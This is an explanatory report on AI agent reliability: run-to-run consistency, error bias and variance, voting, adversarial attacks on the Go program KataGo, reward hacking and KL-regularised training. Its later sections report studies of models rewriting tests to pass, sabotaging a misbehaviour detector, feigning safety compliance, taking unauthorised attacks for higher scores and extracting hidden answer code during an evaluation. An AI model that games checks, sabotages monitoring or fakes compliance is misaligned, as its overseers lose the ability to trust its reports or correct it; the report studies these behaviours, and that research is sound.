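Real errors aren't independent either. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that a confused agent tends to stay confused. For a given number of errors, this clustering leaves more runs with no errors. In eight-step runs where 10% of steps go wrong, 43% of runs have no errors if the errors are independent, compared with 90% if they all fall in one run out of ten. The simple formula can therefore underestimate how many runs succeed and overestimate how quickly a confused agent recovers.

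### What repeated runs show

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers, who presented the work at the ICML 2026 conference, calculate *outcome consistency* as

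C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeeded on task t. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

Accuracy rose a great deal over the 24 months, but Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability. Their measure of reliability combines consistency; robustness to faults, changed data formats and reworded requests; and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

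The consistency formula explains part of the gap between accuracy and reliability. An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score. If a newer model succeeds at that task three times out of five, the score drops from 1 to 0.04, even though the newer model is more useful and its pass^k is no lower. Also, with only five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success would score 0.2 on average instead of zero. Newer agents may therefore be more dependable than older ones even if consistency scores stay flat, but a flat score does mean that many tasks still have an uncertain outcome.

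Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever users could control it, so random sampling can't be the only cause of the variation. Some of it may come from the rounding and server-load effects described earlier, or from changes in the web pages and simulated customers. The reasoning models had no temperature setting and ran with their defaults, so the study can't separate sampling from the other causes for those models. It also used only one agent program for each benchmark.

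A small experiment from a company that builds coding assistants shows how an average can hide this variation. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 cases (16 programming scenarios, each with two kinds of simulated user). The overall quality score barely changed between runs, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.9. But only 15 cases passed the automatic checks in every run. One failed in every run, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

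These results give a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 47%. The consistency is 0.59 by Rabanser and colleagues' formula. The average stays steady because some cases improve while others get worse. Podivilov and colleagues picked a mid-range model because it would show variation, so a stronger one might vary less. Another language model played the user, and differences in what it wrote could have caused some of the variation.

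### What makes a computer-using agent inconsistent

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested possible causes of unreliability by changing one thing at a time. Their agents used a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard to do tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. A strong agent that used GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

Removing the randomness had mixed effects. The researchers ran three smaller models at temperature zero, with calculations that give the same result whatever the server load. Pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three runs, rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three models still completed more tasks in a single run than they completed consistently across three. The computer's own behaviour can still vary, for example when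 a window opens a moment later. A deterministic agent can also get stuck on a poor choice that random sampling would sometimes avoid.

For three stronger models, the researchers changed other parts of the set-up. The table gives pass^3 in per cent.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
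| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Up to five retries, with no explanation of the failure | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
| Up to five retries, with specific feedback | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |
| Clearer instructions and a plan based on earlier runs | 65.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 |

Vague instructions were a large part of the problem. If a request has two reasonable readings and the checker accepts only one, an agent that sometimes picks the other will look unreliable. Clearer instructions also raised the agents' single-run success rates, from 57.6% to 68.1% for GPT-5. Dividing pass^3 by the single-run rate shows whether successes also became more repeatable. For GPT-5 this ratio rose from 79% to 85%, so they did. For Kimi it fell slightly, from 70% to 69%, so Kimi mostly succeeded more often.

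Plans that the researchers drew from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. The researchers suspect that Claude often used code to make changes on the computer that the system reviewing its runs didn't notice.

An ordinary user would probably see smaller gains than these. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the benchmark's marking script to write the clearer instructions, and the simulated user who gave feedback also had information from the marking. A real user may not know in advance which details matter, and may not find out that a run has failed.

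The attempts were also far from independent and equally hard. If GPT-5 had an independent 57.6% chance of success on every attempt, its pass^3 with the original instructions would be 0.576³, or 19%. The actual figure was 45.4%, because the agent nearly always succeeded at some tasks and nearly always failed at others.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 12, while another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4. For the model that always answers 12, all of this error is *bias*, the distance between its average answer and the right one. For the other model, the average answer is exactly right and all of the error is *variance*, the spread of its answers around their average. In general,

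error = bias² + variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to study how capable models will fail. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal would show bias, while one that acts inconsistently would show variance. Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when the model is right on average and all its errors come from inconsistency.

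They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, on software faults, and on questions about AI risk, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually sampled each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions they replaced squared distance with KL divergence, and for software they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed.

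Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were less consistent in attempts with above-average reasoning length than in shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate. Telling a model to reason for longer had a much weaker effect, and made errors slightly more consistent in most of the models. Larger Qwen models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

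Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that the measure provides little evidence about this. Because it is a ratio, a model that almost never errs can still score close to 1. RobertM also argues that a deceptive system could behave well throughout the tests, so its errors there would not reveal what it would do later. A reader of the post added that the best play in some games is random, as with the penalty kicks described earlier, so such a measure could count skill as noise.

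Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the paper, replied that a schemer that consistently achieves the wrong outcome would show up as bias. That answers the objection only if the tests include situations in which the schemer would act on its aims. He also agreed that parts of a blog post about the research were sloppy, and revised it to make explicit that the measure concerns the make-up of a model's errors, not their number. He still defended the result about longer tasks as extremely robust.

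*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer attempts could end in more varied answers whichever model wrote them. For many questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument could support any of them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

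Newer experiments found that a model's errors can also become *more* alike when it reasons. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) likewise found that the wrong answers given by larger models and by models built for reasoning were more concentrated.

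These results cover only wrong answers, so they don't directly contradict Hägele and colleagues. Suppose a model is right half the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Its wrong answers are perfectly consistent, but half of its total squared error is still variance, because it switches between right and wrong. The results do count against the idea that reasoning models fail in scattered, random ways, since many of their failures end in the same wrong answer.

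Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the full analysis on the leading models of 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested some newer models for consistency, but they didn't divide the errors into bias and variance.

### What averaging, voting and checking can repair

Averaging several independent attempts reduces variance but doesn't change bias. If one attempt has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, its expected squared error is 8. Averaging four attempts reduces that to 4 + 1 = 5, and adding more attempts can't bring it below 4. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini on science questions, where variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged and bias didn't change.

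Voting can correct errors in a similar way when answers can't be averaged. Suppose each question has one tempting wrong answer. The majority of 15 independent attempts is right 79% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only 21% of the time if that chance is 40%. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting over up to 64 answers lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems it gave to small models. The overall score could still rise if voting helped enough on the other problems.

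The errors of different attempts are also correlated. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the effective number of votes as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. The paper tried to reduce the correlation by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, and reports that this didn't work.

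Asking several models, or one model several times, doesn't guarantee independent answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three runs of one Gemini model scored 77.4%, slightly below the 78.5% of a single ordinary run, because the runs tended to misread a scene in the same way.

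Weighting each vote by the model's confidence doesn't solve the problem either. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none beat a plain majority vote after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons. In some cases, switching reasoning on reversed the link between confidence and accuracy, so that higher confidence went with wrong answers.

A check can correct a mistake that the attempts share if it uses information they lack, such as the result of running a program. But checkers also make mistakes. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes the wrong answers that further checking corrects from the right answers it spoils. Suppose a vote is right on 70 questions out of 100. A reviewer who corrects half of the 30 wrong answers and spoils a tenth of the right ones raises the score to 78. If the reviewer spoils a quarter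 of the right ones, the score falls to 67.5. The reviewer has to be more careful when the original answers are more accurate.

Voting also works better for answers than for actions. Fifteen copies of an agent can each propose a plan and vote on the plans before acting, but if each copy deletes a different folder first, a later vote won't restore the folders.

### Strong on average, weak in unusual positions

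The Go program KataGo lost nearly every game to an opponent trained by Tony Wang and colleagues, which shows that a shared mistake can persist in a system that is very strong on average. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. In the most effective attack, the opponent lets KataGo surround a small group, so that KataGo's stones form a large circle, and then surrounds the circle from outside. KataGo acts as if the circle were safe until it is too late to save it, although a competent human player would see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

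KataGo's rating didn't reveal this weakness, because a rating averages over the games a program has played. If such a ring appears in one ordinary game in a million, losing all of those games has no visible effect on the average. But an opponent who knows the weakness can produce the ring in almost every game. Even without an attacker, the average is a poor forecast when conditions change, because a rare situation can become common. Replaying a position with different random numbers gives little protection, because every copy of the program misjudges the ring.

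KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training a new attacker against each. The attacker won 91% of its games against the version of KataGo trained on these positions. For the second defence, the researchers alternately trained attackers and a defender for nine rounds, and a new attacker still won 81% of its games. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and the attacker won 78%.

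Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but most of the successful new attacks were still variations on the ring, so the defended programs had learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general rule. Go should be one of the easier places to fix such a weakness, since the rules are fixed, the result of every game is clear, and a program can practise against as many attackers as its developers can train.

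## What does repeated reward optimisation teach when the reward is wrong?

KataGo at least trained on the right reward, since the rules of Go decide who has won. For most other work, developers reward something easier to measure than what they want, such as passing unit tests instead of working code, or a rater's approval instead of a helpful answer. A model can then raise its reward while defeating the purpose of the task, for example by editing the tests so that any code passes. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

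GRPO calculates an attempt's advantage from rewards alone, so it reinforces an attempt that edits the tests as much as one that fixes the code. It reinforces exploits most on hard problems, where a cheating attempt may be the only one in its group to pass and so gets a large advantage.

Training can reinforce an exploit or a solution only after it appears in a sampled attempt. Methods that protect entropy keep attempts varied, which helps a model find both sooner.

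### How a rare exploit takes over

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The model gives A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. C is the worst answer but gets the highest reward because it has surface features that the reward overrates. A developer who checked a few ordinary answers would see mostly A and B and conclude that better answers get higher rewards.

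Suppose each update multiplies an answer's probability by e raised to the power of its reward, then rescales the three probabilities so they add up to 1. Real training is more complicated, but it similarly favours answers with higher rewards.

| Updates | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.613 | 0.86 |
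| 100 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.639 | 0.43 |

Quality improves at first because A replaces B. C's reward is only 0.02 higher than A's, so C gains on A a little with each update and overtakes it after 160 updates. Someone watching only the average reward would see it rise throughout.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless case of this at OpenAI. The company trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, but the reward model also happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models in training began to mention these creatures more often. OpenAI then used their answers to train newer models, and several versions of ChatGPT came to mention them more often too.

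### True reward against measured reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of this effect. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers and used them as imperfect proxies. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold reward model.

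They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model. They measured how far each method had moved the model's answers as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold reward closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

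where α reflects the early gain, β reflects how quickly errors in the proxy eat into it, and both depend on the method and the proxy. As a made-up example, take α = 1 and β = 0.2. The best-of-n gain then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and by d = 5 nothing is left of it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

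Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy.

Random noise in the reward can't produce the fall on its own. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the true reward still rises with the proxy, by a fraction

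Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

of the proxy's rise. With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. For the true reward to fall, something else has to go wrong, such as an answer like C that combines a high reward with low quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, names padded answers, agreement with the user and made-up reasoning as strategies that open such a gap.

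*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. But not every imperfect reward leads to a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. The same paper cites work from 2025 that found other possible patterns, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by improvement.

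### Choosing the best of n or training repeatedly

Best-of-n can pick an answer only if it appears among the n samples, so the chance of picking it is at most n times its chance in a single sample. With n = 16, an exploit that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a single sample has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of being picked. In the example, answer C rises from 2% to 28%, just under its limit of 32%.

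The whole distribution can't move far either. Rank all the model's possible answers by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that one sampled answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. If there are no ties, the best of n falls at point u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives a KL divergence of

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the true divergence is never larger than this.

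Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the result of the last one. If an exploit's probability starts at one in a thousand and rises by 20% each round, it passes 50% after 35 rounds. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

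The limit on best-of-n also disappears if developers train the model on the chosen answers and then repeat the process. Five rounds of best-of-16 could multiply an answer's probability by up to 16⁵, or more than a million. The limit doesn't help much when an exploit is already common. With n = 16, an exploit that appears in 20% of samples and has the highest reward is chosen 97% of the time.

Best-of-n isn't always the better choice, though. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at the same proxy reward, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak gold reward.

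### Penalising drift from the base model

Developers can also give reinforcement learning a limit by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises

E[U] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where U is the proxy reward, π is the new policy, π₀ is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is *KL regularisation*. The best policy under it multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(U/β) and rescales. In the three-answer example, a β of 0.05 gives exactly the row for 20 updates, and a β of 0.005 gives the row for 200. The penalty picks a stopping point on the same path, and it is useful only if that point comes before C takes over.

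Gao and colleagues saw something similar in practice. The KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would, but it didn't raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence. They warn that other training settings might change this result.

How far a model can safely drift depends on how much its developers know about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

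σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more drift can't increase the true reward further, so K should grow only logarithmically with M. More data also helps slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by about 40%.

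Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the people. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, but one based on ln M explained 99.0%, so that test barely distinguishes them. The square root's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies. The researchers reweighted or selected from a fixed set of answers instead of training a policy, so they haven't shown that the rule holds in a real reinforcement-learning run.

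Small drift from the original model does not guarantee safety. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-back questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was only about 0.007 at step 45. Training software often logs KL divergence per token, and the figure for a whole answer would be much larger, so this number may not be comparable with Gao and colleagues' figures. By the end of training, answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points.

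A KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward have *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger. Suppose the base model gives a certain answer once in a billion samples, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The KL divergence increases by only about 0.013, because the model behaves as before the other 99.9% of the time. If rewards follow a normal distribution, an answer this rare scores about six standard deviations above average, so the average reward rises by only 0.006 standard deviations. But if an error gives that answer a reward of a million, the average rises by a thousand.

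Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the errors in a proxy reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the base model and having almost no KL divergence from it. They don't prove that training will find such a policy. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, but such independence is unlikely in practice.

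Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, the best ones scored only modestly and were so improbable that using one of them in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13. A capped reward, such as a pass-or-fail one, avoids the heavy-tailed problem. The cap doesn't prevent reward hacking, because a program that rewrites its tests can still earn the full reward of 1.

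### Picking at random from the better options

Randomness can also make a system safer. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented an alternative to maximising called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with maximising through an AI that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what a competent person might do. It ranks the actions by estimated reward, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability.

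No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If c is any measure of harm that is never negative, it follows that

E[c under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[c under the trusted distribution]

If the trusted distribution leads to disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 10% does so at most one time in 100,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance what the disaster is or what the reward leaves out.

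In the three-answer example, a quantilizer with q = 50% keeps all of C's 2% and 48 percentage points of A's 49%. It gives A 96% of the time, and its average true quality is 0.88, higher than in any row of the training table. With q = 10%, it gives C 20% of the time, and its average true quality is 0.80. A system that always picked the answer with the highest reward would choose C, for a true quality of 0.4.

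The objection is that a quantilizer's behaviour depends heavily on the trusted distribution. If that distribution comes from a model that already cheats on 5% of its attempts, and cheating earns the highest reward, a quantilizer with q = 5% cheats every time. The limit also applies to good actions, so a brilliant plan that the trusted distribution produces once in a million attempts remains very unlikely. Lowering q to find better plans weakens the protection by the same factor.

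The protection also weakens if the system makes its choices one at a time. With q = 10% at each of ten steps, the probability of a particular sequence could rise by a factor of ten billion. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but the system then has to predict how each plan will turn out.

Kwa and colleagues also studied accepting only outcomes above some reward threshold, which is close to what a quantilizer does. They proved that if the errors are independent of true quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back down to that of the base model. A strict quantilizer could then take on more risk without achieving better average quality than the base model.

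### How models learn to cheat

Researchers can rarely measure cheating exactly when they use real rewards, so *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which they can. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file that contains the problem and the file that contains the test. It earns the reward if the test passes, while the researchers separately check whether the arithmetic solves the original problem.

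Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the models that hadn't cheated, but first fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of those had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. The models still almost never cheated after fine-tuning, but several began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one Qwen model ended up cheating in over 96% of its answers. Some models abandoned correct solutions they had been able to find.

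This resembles answer C's rise from 2%, but the starting share alone didn't determine the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B was given the same examples and almost never cheated. In three smaller models, the researchers varied the share of cheating examples from 5% to 20% while keeping the total at 2,000. With 5%, cheating started latest and, in two of the models, levelled off at a lower rate. In the third, it eventually reached about 80% whatever the starting share.

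Fine-tuning also affected how the models cheated. The Qwen model with the 96% rate nearly always rewrote the test. A smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the target number to one it could reach. Random sampling had some effect on the first model, which cheated in 85% of its answers at a temperature of 1, but almost none on the second, which stayed at about 60%.

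Telling a model not to cheat may not help. Rogero reproduces a test from 2025 in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% with the words "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only the methods the task's designer intended. According to Rogero, tests and environments that are harder to exploit do reduce cheating, but models often look for another exploit when developers block one.

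### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns one exploit may also start to misbehave in ways that earned it no reward. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment on this that Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour.

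Anthropic then tried to correct the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences supply the reward. Afterwards, the model behaved well in ordinary chats but still misbehaved in programming tasks, so a test using only chats would have missed the problem.

A different remedy, *inoculation prompting*, worked better. During training, the prompt states that exploiting the reward is allowed. In the experiment, the model still cheated but showed far less of the other misbehaviour, while prompts that strictly forbade cheating led to more of that misbehaviour. One explanation is that a model with permission to cheat isn't breaking a rule, so training doesn't reinforce a general willingness to break rules. Anthropic uses the method to train Claude, but Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why it works and that Anthropic recommends it only alongside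 other safeguards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour so that it appears only in certain contexts.

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew could be exploited (Qi, Wright et al., 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). In simulations with a grader, the model took seriously harmful actions to get a higher score, including unauthorised attacks that the version before this training never made. It appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader, and unlike the model in the November study, it showed no sign of sabotaging research. How reward hacking affects a model's other behaviour may therefore depend on the details of training. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to recent incidents such as the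 one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

Anthropic deliberately chose exploitable environments in both studies, so neither shows how often this happens in ordinary training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides some further support for the effect. Training a model only to cheat on programming tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it only on sycophancy raised its rate of cheating in code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

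In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for a reward-seeking motive. According to Rogero's summary, they gave OpenAI's o3 model beliefs about what users wanted and what the grader preferred, and tested cases where the two conflicted. The model favoured the grader, and more strongly as its training progressed.

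### When cheating makes ability hard to measure

Cheating also distorts tests of what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

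| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The same attempts produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how cheating is scored. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

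It is unclear whether models will cheat more as they improve. Rogero cites two studies that found more cheating in more capable models, though each found an exception in one company's models. A third study Rogero cites found less cheating in more capable models.

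## How can a system that keeps changing be tested and kept within limits?

METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol at least describe the same model. But if a developer keeps training a model after testing it, even an accurate measurement goes out of date once the weights change.

A *frozen* model keeps the same weights however much people use it, although its sampled answers vary. A model released in *versions* is frozen between releases, and each release has weights from a new round of training. A model that *learns in use* changes its weights in response to its users.

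### Which deployed systems change

A downloaded open-weight model is the clearest example of a frozen system, because its weights change only if the owner changes them. Most commercial providers give users a new model only as part of a named release every few months, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). But one name can cover several models. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). GitHub likewise shipped several major updates to the model that suggests edits in its Copilot programming tool.

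Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its models much faster. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. People's reactions supply the reward. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

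0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does better by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. The training method needs samples from the current weights, so Cursor has to give each new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) to users before it can take the next training step. In September 2025, one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The model that came out of this training made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If both figures refer to the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions.

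In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor trains each new checkpoint on billions of tokens from users' sessions and can produce one as often as every five hours. In a comparison on real users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

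Even Composer changes through very frequent versions: Cursor trains new weights, tests them and then swaps them in. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* demonstrates something closer to learning in use. An editor plugin reports whether the user accepted each suggestion within ten seconds, and the system updates immediately from these reports. This is an open-source demonstration, not a widely used product. None of these accounts describes a model whose weights change in the middle of a conversation.

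A system can also change while its weights stay fixed. Many chatbots store notes about a user and read them later, and developers can rewrite the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation.

### What clean test runs prove

The earlier formula for finding a rare success also applies to failures. Testers who see no failures in n independent runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below

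3 / n

To show that a model fails less than once in a million runs, testers need three million runs without a failure. If one run fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

Whether this is practical depends on the task. Cursor's Tab model handles three million requests in about 11 minutes. If each run is an hour of work by an agent, 1,000 copies running nonstop would need 125 days to complete three million runs. A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high, because at 400 million requests a day it allows 400 failures daily.

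The bound also assumes that testers draw their runs from the same mix of requests the model will receive in use. Suppose the model fails only on medical questions, once in every 10,000, and medical questions make up 1% of the tests. The overall failure rate is one in a million. If a hospital adopts the model and medical questions rise to 20% of its traffic, the rate becomes one in 50,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

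Sampling settings also affect how likely a harmful output is. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 can increase the probability of a harmful token from one in a million to about one in a thousand, if a single harmless token has nearly all the remaining probability.

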